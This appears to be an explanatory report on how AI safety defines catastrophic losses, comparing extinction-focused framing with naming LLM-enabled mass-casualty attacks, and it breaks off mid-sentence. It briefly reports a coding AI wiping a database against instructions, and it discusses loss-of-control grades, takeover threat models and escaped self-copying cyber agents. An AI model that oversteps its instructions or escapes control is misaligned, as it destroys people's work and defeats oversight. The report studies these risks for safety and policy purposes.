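# Which Catastrophic Losses AI Safety Aims to Prevent, and Whether to Name Mass-Casualty Events Explicitly

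## Losses, hazards and degrees of severity

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field, who work for AI companies, universities, governments and charities, disagree about which harms matter most. Some work mainly to prevent human extinction. Others worry more about attacks and accidents that could kill dozens to millions of people. A third group emphasizes harms that aren't single events and aren't measured in deaths, such as mass unemployment or the gradual concentration of power among a few people.

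People who work on AI safety disagree about how plainly to describe the outcomes they fear. The sharpest disagreement concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks, and that companies use to build chatbots. An LLM might help somebody plan a massacre or make a weapon. The question is whether a company, legislature or research group should explicitly name this as an outcome to prevent, or whether the term "catastrophic risk" is enough and perhaps safer. The answer depends partly on a few terms that people in the field use loosely, some of which have stricter meanings in older branches of engineering.

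### Losses, hazards and threat models

Engineers who work on aircraft and power plants decide what to prevent using methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which begins by listing losses and works back to their causes. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system treat as unacceptable and set out to prevent. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give deaths and injuries as examples, but also pollution, a failed mission and a leaked secret. The list depends on what managers, regulators or customers say they value, and the analyst turns each value into the corresponding loss. Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to record any loss they have deliberately left out, so that others can see the omission was intended.

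A hazard is a state of a system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to explain the difference between a hazard and a loss. A release of radioactive material, a nearby city and the direction of the wind may all contribute to deaths, but engineers cannot control the wind and may not control the city's location. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A hazard must also be a state that nobody wants. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. An example of a hazard is "Aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation". Reversing this condition gives the safety requirement that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. If they fail to, somebody must notice and prevent a collision.

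For a language model, the loss might be a large number of deaths. The developer can control the model's answers but not the attacker's intentions or the quality of the local hospitals, so a hazard on the handbook's pattern would be "the model gives practical help with a mass killing to someone who intends one". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines the hazard differently. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. That comes close to treating an aircraft's flight as a hazard, since, as Chin notes, the same biological capabilities also serve medical research. A developer who adopts the first wording will try to control who gets help, while one who adopts Chin's may have to build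 a less knowledgeable model.

A threat model connects a hazard to a loss by describing who or what could cause the loss, by which route, and which barriers would have to fail. Chin objects that the term implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. This report uses the term broadly enough to cover both a terrorist using a chatbot and an AI system that cripples a power grid while pursuing a badly specified goal.

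### A scale of severity

Five degrees of loss cover most of what AI safety researchers discuss.

| Degree | What happens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty event | A single event kills or seriously injures dozens of people or more | Society as a whole carries on |
| Global catastrophe | Death or damage reaches a worldwide scale | Possible, perhaps over generations |
| Irreversible collapse | Most economic and technical capacity disappears and never returns | None, though people survive |
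| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, perhaps in comfort, but never again direct their own future | None |
| Extinction | Every living human dies | None |

The starting point of the first row is a matter of choice, and laws and company policies use different numbers. The row also covers a very wide range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) divides deaths into six levels, which begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. Its examples include a plane crash for the second level, the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the third and a third world war for the sixth. The steps between levels grow from a factor of 20 at the bottom to more than 140 at the top, on the reasoning that harm from AI can cascade through society.

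Coarser scales hide differences that matter for this subject. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, using a five-level scale. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm meant anything above that, up to a million deaths. An attack that killed 150 people and one that killed 900,000 would both be rated "severe".

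Two published thresholds for a global catastrophe differ by a factor of about 200 in deaths. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss as a global catastrophe. They rule out 10,000 deaths and deliberately leave the range in between vague. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on extreme climate change, sets the threshold at the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people according to Grey and Segerie (2025) in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, meets the first threshold but not the second.

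Other definitions use different thresholds. A 2016 report from the Global Challenges Foundation used roughly a tenth of the world's population, according to ScienceAlert. Saeri and colleagues begin "catastrophic" at one million deaths or 100 billion dollars. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave no number and asked whether an event could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. So a reader who sees "catastrophic risk" without a definition cannot tell whether the writer means one million deaths or two billion.

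The bottom three rows of the table are all existential catastrophes, meaning either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects while some or all people survive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes four classes: humanity might die out, survive but stagnate permanently (for instance after a collapse), reach full technological development in a form that is irreparably bad, or reach a good state and later ruin it. Bostrom treats the four as comparably serious because each would forfeit a vast future, so the order of the three rows is not a ranking.

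Permanence sets all of these apart, and it is hard to establish. Bostrom accepts that civilisation might well rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. The definition is also disputed. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to judge an event by how the future actually turns out or by the prospects at the time. The two judgements can differ, because survivors might recover from a collapse even when recovery was very unlikely.

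Societal harm belongs on a separate scale of severity. It is damage to institutions, livelihoods, relationships or the distribution of power that builds up across many events, and it ranges from a town losing its only newspaper to a permanent dictatorship. Placing it below mass-casualty events treats a different kind of loss as a milder one. Attempts to convert societal harm into deaths seem strained. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* puts Brexit on the same level as the Iraq War, at 40,000 deaths or more. Saeri and colleagues grouped "authoritarian lock-in" with a million deaths, then conceded that it might sit closer to 100 million. The choice of unit also matters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that appetites for risk may differ significantly if people measure quality of life instead of lives lost. At the extreme, a societal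 harm can also be an existential catastrophe, as a permanent worldwide tyranny would be.

### Three sources, and degrees of lost control

Writers on the subject usually trace AI catastrophe to three sources, which Grey and Segerie call misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, and misalignment is an AI system acting against its makers' intentions. Systemic risk is harm that no single party intended, arising from pressures across society such as automation that strips people of income and influence. Real cases will often mix the three. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the scientific evidence, uses nearly the same grouping, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

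Discussions of misalignment soon turn to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Most writers treat this as a hazard, because the harm comes from what the system does next. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report that this view is more common, but they also cite an argument that losing control is a harm in itself. They list extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control among the losses that could follow.

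Two prominent definitions of loss of control cover very different events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) applies both definitions to a real incident in which a coding system wiped a database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers the incident, but the report's definition does not because people regained control easily.

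Stix and colleagues propose three grades to sort this out:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Its upper limit is about 1.4 billion dollars of damage, a line that comes from an American government assessment of national-level threats, with an adjustment for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
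- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be.

To arrive at these grades, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Eight of the 12 fell into the bounded grade and four, all extinction scenarios, into the strict one. The vocabulary is useful, but the measurement behind it is weak. They meant to plot severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to stop) but used the same cost estimate for both. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so in practice their strict grade covers only extinction.

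### LLM-involved and LLM-enabled attacks

In cases of misuse, an attack is LLM-involved if the attacker used a language model, and also LLM-enabled if it would have failed or done much less harm without the model. Suppose a man with no scientific training releases a poison in a crowded station, killing forty people, and police find months of chatbot conversations on his laptop. If he used the chatbot to look up train times and polish a farewell letter, but learned to make the poison from a relative who is a chemist, the attack is only LLM-involved. If he had no such relative, had failed for a year with search engines and library books, and succeeded only after the model found his mistake, the attack is LLM-enabled.

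If an attack kills forty people, the first news reports would probably read the same whether a language model enabled the attack or was only involved in it. Chat logs can show that the attacker used a model, but deciding whether it enabled the attack requires judging what he would have managed without it. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other tools available, such as a search engine. Every enabled attack also involves a model, but even a long list of attacks involving models does not show that language models have added to the death toll.

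### One loss at five levels of detail

People who agree entirely about what to prevent can still word it very differently. Here is one loss, from the vaguest wording to the most detailed:

1. "AI could be harmful."
2. "Catastrophic risk."
3. "An attack that kills many people."
4. "A pathogen release by an untrained person helped by a language model, killing more than 1,000."
5. Operational instructions, meaning a text detailed enough for a reader to carry out the attack.

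The first wording does not specify the condition to avoid, a fault that Leveson and Thomas warn against. Analysts who write "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" have only said that the flight is unsafe, and they struggle with the rest of the analysis as a result. The second wording excludes small harms, but it covers death tolls that differ by a factor of thousands, and it applies to both a terrorist and a runaway AI system. Chin finds much writing about extinction from AI similarly vague, because it seldom sets out the steps that would lead there from present systems. The third wording at least specifies a human attacker and mass deaths, but not the number of deaths, the method or any role for AI.

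The fourth states most of a threat model in one line, but "helped" leaves unclear whether the attack was LLM-enabled or merely LLM-involved. The sentence also conflicts with the handbook's separate advice to keep specific causes out of the list of losses. An engineer who followed that advice would keep all the parts of the sentence but record them separately, with more than 1,000 deaths as the loss, the model's help as the hazard, and the untrained person later, in a scenario.

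The dispute is about the second, third and fourth levels. Nobody argues for publishing the fifth, which is clearly an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information that someone could use to do harm. The wording at the fourth level doesn't include an organism, materials or a method. An attacker could learn from it only that other people think such an attack is possible, and the two sides disagree about how much that would help the attacker.

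## The view that human extinction is the loss to name

Human extinction is the easiest of the losses to define because it means no one is left alive, so nobody has to choose a minimum death toll. Some researchers and campaigners argue that anyone explaining AI safety should name extinction first, in plain words, even to an audience that may find it outlandish.

The most prominent proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science, business and war. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.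 ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 British lawmakers, holds that most politicians have never heard the danger described.

Many more people accept a weaker version. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in AI. The statement doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction or give a probability, which probably helped people with very different estimates to sign. Hinton himself has given a 10% chance within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk above 50%.

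### Why the last one per cent matters

The case for putting extinction first often starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asks how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, and he thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to disagree, since going from peace to the first war adds nearly all the deaths.

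With today's population, a war that killed 99% would leave about 80 million people, whose descendants could in time rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion years. The deaths of the last 80 million would therefore also prevent nearly all the history that might otherwise have followed.

Bostrom roughly estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, then 10 million billion people are still to come, more than a million for each person alive now. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), adds reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on the number of future people. Extinction would end a project that past generations handed down, for instance, and humans may be the only beings in the universe capable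 of moral thought. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century.

The argument depends on treating the absence of future people as a loss, and some philosophers deny that it is one. They argue that people who never exist can't miss out on anything. On their view, extinction is terrible mainly because it kills everyone now alive, so killing the last 1% of people is roughly as bad as killing any other 1%.

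Parfit's reasoning applies just as well to the other existential catastrophes, so even for readers who accept his ranking, it supports naming the whole category. "Extinction" is shorter and clearer, but it covers only part of that category. The ranking also does not cover how likely each outcome is.

### Candour and the SB 1047 dispute

A separate argument is about honesty. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, complains that people who privately fear superintelligence often talk to politicians about something milder because they expect it to be better received. He thinks this takes up the meeting with a lesser problem and makes the larger one harder to raise a year later. He also thinks listeners notice when a speaker's proposals don't match the speaker's fears, as when someone who believes everyone is about to die asks for annual reports.

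Soares also doubts that the milder subject is more palatable. He recalls a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years.

One of Soares's examples of evasion is a person whose pressing fear is superintelligence but who says that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. A biosecurity specialist who said the same thing might be candid. Soares also calls it commendable that a California senator tried to deal with threats short of extinction. He objects to using bioweapons as a stand-in for another fear, but that objection is no reason to leave them off a list of losses.

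MIRI adopted this bluntness as policy in its 2024 communications strategy. Its goal is a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, and it expects ordinary coalition-building to reduce any law for such a halt to a useless compromise. It says that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public. MIRI accepts that its staff may lose invitations in the short term.

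The argument over whether candour works has centred on California's SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. During the drafting, Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be far more explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to match. One of them, a friend, thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares instead took the veto as proof that the cautious message had failed, since politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance still talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a favour to its biggest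 companies. He thought they did so because nobody had told them plainly that human survival was at stake.

Letters from the time complicate both readings. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Four days later the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation" and pointed instead to new pathogens and to cyberattacks on the power grid and the banks. The bill was thus labelled as being about existential risk despite its milder content, which supports Soares's case. But Lofgren meant the label as a criticism, and a bill openly focused on extinction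 would have drawn more such criticism, which supports the drafter's case. After the veto, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, welcomed the possibility that existential and catastrophic risk was losing influence over the debate, in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*.

The governor's stated reason had little to do with either theory. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size instead of by the risks they posed. The bill's supporters didn't believe him, and *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous sources among them, blames wealthy opponents to whom Newsom owed favours, in particular the investor Ron Conway. The bill's wording had not stopped the two houses from passing it, by 49 votes to 15 and 29 to 9. One veto by a politician with several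 possible motives is poor evidence about how lawmakers react to the word "extinction".

Soares concedes that the episode fits both views. In the comments under his essay, he recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass, though he says this may be hindsight. He hoped a blunter bill would have a better effect on the public conversation. A commenter who disagreed asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and could not think of anyone.

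Soares's better evidence is the reception of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 admitted some surprise, but added that success in 2025 doesn't show that the same approach would have worked in 2023. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. Soares reports that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public.

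### Losing to a stronger player

Sceptics often ask how, exactly, an AI would kill everyone. MIRI answers with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing Stockfish, the strongest chess program, can't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish does. The beginner can still be almost certain of losing. Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, asks people to think of the whole world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than humans. In *The Problem*, MIRI adds that the real world is harder to defend than a chessboard because it gives an attacker many more options. On this reasoning, a failure to describe the attack in advance is no evidence of safety.

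In the comments under MIRI's strategy, one critic complains that an argument of this kind makes no checkable predictions about what happens before the end. A defender answers that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another commenter agrees, but replies that those scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that people would distrust them if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can likewise say where it will appear before then. A theory about the end of the world should also predict at least some of what happens beforehand.

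The chess analogy shows that a person can be confident of a result without knowing the moves, but it doesn't show that anyone should be equally confident about AI. Confidence in Stockfish rests on an enormous record of games, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess also starts with equal forces. If Stockfish had only a king and two pawns against a full set, a competent club player would beat it however well it calculated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that an AI may excel at mathematics yet have little influence beyond the setting where people use it, because what it can do in the world also depends on its access to tools and systems, its freedom to act without approval and its ability to keep running.

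Chess also takes the conflict for granted. Stockfish's makers built it to win, whereas the claim that a superintelligence would act against people needs an argument of its own, and so does the claim that losing would mean death. MIRI offers three reasons for expecting both:

- People depend on air, water, food and land, all of which an AI could put to other uses.
- People might build a second superintelligence with different goals, so an AI would gain by removing them as potential rivals.
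- A fast-growing machine industry could make the planet uninhabitable through heat and waste, perhaps within months, without anyone or anything aiming at that result.

None of these requires hatred. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of horses after the invention of the car, when their survival came to depend on human affection instead of their usefulness. Many horses died, but the species survived because people liked horses enough to keep some. MIRI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a separate claim, that developers using present methods would fail to give a superintelligence even a modest and lasting concern for people.

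### From mass death to extinction

Even a disaster that killed billions of people would fall short of extinction. The survivors would be spread across the world, some would depend little on modern infrastructure, and many would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat extinction as the end of a chain in which every link needs its own evidence. For routes that pass through a great disaster, the chain runs roughly as follows:

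1. An AI system fails, or someone misuses it.
2. The failure or misuse has serious effects outside the computer.
3. The effects spread widely, for example from electricity to communications and then to food supplies.
4. People try to stop the spread and cannot.
5. The damage reaches the scale of civilisation.
6. The survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. The last of them die.

The list is meant as an illustration, and some routes to extinction would skip steps or take several at once. Slow disempowerment, for instance, needs no disaster. Still, the list shows how much anyone who claims AI could cause extinction has to explain. Evidence that an AI can knock out a power grid is relevant to the second step and perhaps the third. It doesn't explain why engineers couldn't restore the power, or why people who never had electricity would die.

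Sienicki and Sienicki also put the distinction into a formula. For extinctions that come about through a catastrophe,

P(extinction through catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity survives, given that the catastrophe happens. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability and estimates nothing by itself. With invented numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of survival give a 0.5% chance of extinction. If Q were only 50%, the same catastrophe would bring a 5% chance. Arguments about extinction often concentrate on the first factor and say little about the second.

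### RAND's search for a route

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, covers only the loss of the entire human species and excludes lesser catastrophes such as the collapse of society. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American, lead author Michael Vermeer explained that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

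The team examined three routes:

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and dispersed, and all 12,000 or so warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | A combination could approach 100% lethality, but isolated communities would have to die too |
| Climate manipulation | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger gases | A few hundred megatons would leave nowhere habitable, if an AI could get them made undetected |

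The figures for pathogens show that mass death is far from extinction, so the gap between Parfit's two wars is large in practice as well as in value. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only about 8,000, a disease would have to kill 99.9999%.

The RAND team concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build such a system, perhaps without meaning to, and says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. But he opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to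 avoid a highly uncertain disaster. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and doing research on AI safety.

The study is useful because it replaces a general fear with specific obstacles. Its weakness is that it examines only three threats, all of which people already know about. These are a natural place to start, but failing to find an easy route to extinction among them is little evidence against a fourth, especially one that only a more capable mind would think of. The chess argument is strong on this point, provided that the AI is as capable as MIRI expects.

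### An adversary that keeps going

In a direct reply to the RAND study, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) argues that RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone at once, but conquerors seldom do that. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that Germany gained control by killing about 0.01% of the inhabitants. An AI that gained control over humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

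The Dutch case partly supports this argument. The occupiers used their control of the country to deport and murder about 100,000 of its Jews, which they could not have done from the air. But the German army was already in the Netherlands when Rotterdam burned, so the relatively few deaths there were only a small part of why surrender seemed unavoidable. Armies from outside ended the occupation after five years, but there would be no outside armies if an AI controlled the whole world.

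A persistent adversary therefore changes the second factor in the formula. After an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, survivors in a remote valley mainly face hunger and cold, and their isolation protects them from much else. An adversary, however, could look for them. If it made 20 independent attempts to kill them all, and each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that every attempt failed would be about 12%. This is consistent with RAND's findings, since Vermeer says that full extinction would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

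RAND and its critics agree more than their titles suggest. Both think extinction would require a capable AI that keeps acting after the first disaster. They disagree about how likely anyone is to build one, and about whether it would have to aim at extinction. RAND lists that objective as a requirement, while MIRI expects people to die as a by-product of other goals. A commenter on the Observatory's reply still wanted at least one concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone, and accused the reply of shifting the question from extinction to control. The complaint is fair, though an AI that already controlled the world would have little need for an ingenious method.

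For somebody who lists extinction as a loss, this moves the practical work earlier in the chain, to when developers can still prevent loss of control.

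## The view that mass-casualty events should be named explicitly

Some people in AI safety want companies and lawmakers to write "an attack that a language model helps to carry out, killing many people" instead of "catastrophic risk". Their main argument is that engineers can turn the longer phrase into a test, while the shorter one gives them nothing to start from. A company can test whether its chatbot helps people plan a mass killing, but nobody can run an experiment on extinction. One way to check this argument is to apply the same procedure to a specific loss and a vague one.

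### From a pathogen release to a test

Suppose the loss is the one described earlier, in which an untrained person releases a pathogen with a language model's help and kills more than 1,000 people. The engineering method STPA splits that sentence up:

1. The loss is that more than 1,000 people die in a single event.
2. The hazard is that the model gives an untrained person who wants to kill more practical help with releasing a pathogen than a search engine would.
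3. The constraint reverses the hazard, so the model must not give such a person more help than a search engine would. If it does, the developer must notice and cut the help off.
4. For the test, volunteers without expert training play the attacker. Some use the model and others only a search engine, and specialists grade the plans without knowing which are which. The model fails if the plans written with it are better by more than a margin the developer fixed in advance.
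5. One named executive decides whether to release the model, and answers for it if the model goes out after failing.

The constraint doesn't mention refusals, filters or limits on access. The *STPA Handbook* advises against choosing a solution this early, because engineers might then overlook a better one. A developer can't see what a user intends, so in the role-play test the volunteer's instructions include the intention. Researchers have begun to derive constraints for other AI hazards in the same way. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities.

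Amazon has run a test much like the one in step 4, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, or to plan how to obtain nuclear material. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only a search engine, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The third group let the researchers measure help with improving a plan separately from help with starting one. Experts on weapons and on terrorism graded each plan at least four times. Under the main rule, the model failed if it raised any score by at least a tenth of the scale, with statistical significance,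 for both new and revised plans.

The model passed for three kinds of weapon, including biological ones, but failed for radiological weapons. Amazon changed its training and updated its content filter, and the model then passed a second test. But the experts also found expert-level instruction for all four kinds, in 19% to 69% of the cases they rated. A company that tested only for expert-level instruction would have raised the alarm about all four, whereas the comparison with a search engine showed where the model made a material difference.

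The test has two weaknesses. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are opinions about what would have happened. The margin is also generous, since a model that nearly tripled the estimated chance of success, from 5% to 14%, would still pass on that measure. But readers can object to the margin only because the researchers published it.

Companies often leave out the last step, which is to name the person responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Meta has since published a new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides on each release. That is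 an improvement, though it would be clearer to have one person sign off on every release.

### The same steps with "AI causes severe harm"

The loss "AI causes severe harm" breaks a rule of the method by including a cause. Without the cause, it becomes "severe harm occurs". The matching hazard would be something like "the model is in a state that leads to severe harm", which only repeats the loss. This is the same mistake as writing that an aircraft "experiences unsafe flight".

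An engineer can still reverse the sentence and write that the model must not enter a state that leads to severe harm, but no test follows from that. The engineer doesn't know what task to give the volunteers, or whether the graders should be virologists, bank regulators or child psychologists. The company can make an executive responsible for preventing severe harm, but nobody could show that the executive had failed. The derivation therefore stops at the hazard, even though somebody could fill in the rest of the form.

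The engineer could make "severe harm" usable by asking what it includes, and the answers would be named losses. Companies already do this. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes threat modelling as moving from broad catastrophic contexts to specific outcomes. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI. So someone eventually names the losses, whatever the public document says. If the public wording is vague, the people who design the tests probably name them, and people outside the company may never learn which losses were included.

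### Budgets, outside checks and specialists

A company can budget for preventing a named loss because STPA traces every constraint back to the loss it is meant to prevent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an example in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Anthropic runs filters that detect and block answers related to bioweapons, and for some models they cost close to 5% of the total cost of running the model. Because this spending is tied to bioweapons, an investor or a biosecurity specialist can question whether it is too high or too low, which would be hard to do if its stated purpose were only to prevent severe harm.

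Naming specific losses also makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy, but it is unclear what would count as a violation, and vague commitments make that harder to determine.

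Specialists outside AI can judge a named attack too. Amodei worries that a model could guide a disturbed person of average ability through making a biological weapon, over weeks or months. He thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that such people may not want to make one. A biological attack might infect the attacker, can't easily target particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Months of careful work may also take more patience than most of them have. Amodei considers this weak protection, since some terrorists are patient and one attack would be enough. People who study terrorism can check both sides of that argument against what attackers have done. Public health officials can prepare for an outbreak with early detection, protective equipment and faster vaccines, whether or not they have a view on AI.

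A claim that names a specific event can also turn out to be wrong. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to bioweapons. Amazon's researchers found no material uplift for biological weapons from their own model. Both findings could be right, since the models differed and a near-tripling from a low starting point could pass Amazon's test. But the two companies are measuring similar things. Someone who warns only of "catastrophic risk" can't be proved wrong in this way. That may be part of the phrase's appeal, since specific claims and policies attract specific criticism, which some people want to avoid.

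### Dangers that don't need superintelligence

Concern about LLM-enabled attacks doesn't depend on whether anyone builds a superintelligence, which matters to people who find the extinction argument too speculative. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", by which they mean arguments from general principles. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are among their examples. In their view, this work shows that a catastrophe is conceivable but not what to do about it. They add that it can encourage delay, because readers may conclude that they have time to wait for clearer signs.

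Dubber and Lazar's example is a military AI agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human direction. States have a motive to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because being able to cut those off gives them leverage over an enemy. An agent that escaped its makers' control could copy itself and, unlike a robot tank, would not run out of fuel or ammunition. When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, but they argued that the remaining work was mainly to combine existing tools. They propose similarly concrete remedies, saying that governments should keep such agents away from rogue groups, develop ways to weaken one that escapes, and give essential services backups that work without computers.

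Dubber and Lazar describe how a catastrophe could happen more precisely than they describe the losses it would cause. They borrow a definition of catastrophic risk that refers to "enormous losses" without giving a number, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. A cyberattack that shut down several hospitals and killed 300 people would be a mass-casualty event but would fall far below that scale.

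Stories about AI takeover tend to end with familiar means such as engineered diseases, drones, nuclear missiles or starvation, although MIRI's chess analogy suggests that nobody can predict the method a superior mind would use. If those familiar means are the most likely ways for people to die, governments can guard against them now, whoever or whatever might use them.

### What Meta and Amodei name and withhold

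Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". It decides which outcomes it must prevent, works out scenarios that could bring them about, and tests how much a model would contribute to each scenario. Its reason for starting with outcomes is that they change more slowly than the abilities of AI models. An outcome has to meet four conditions to get on the list:

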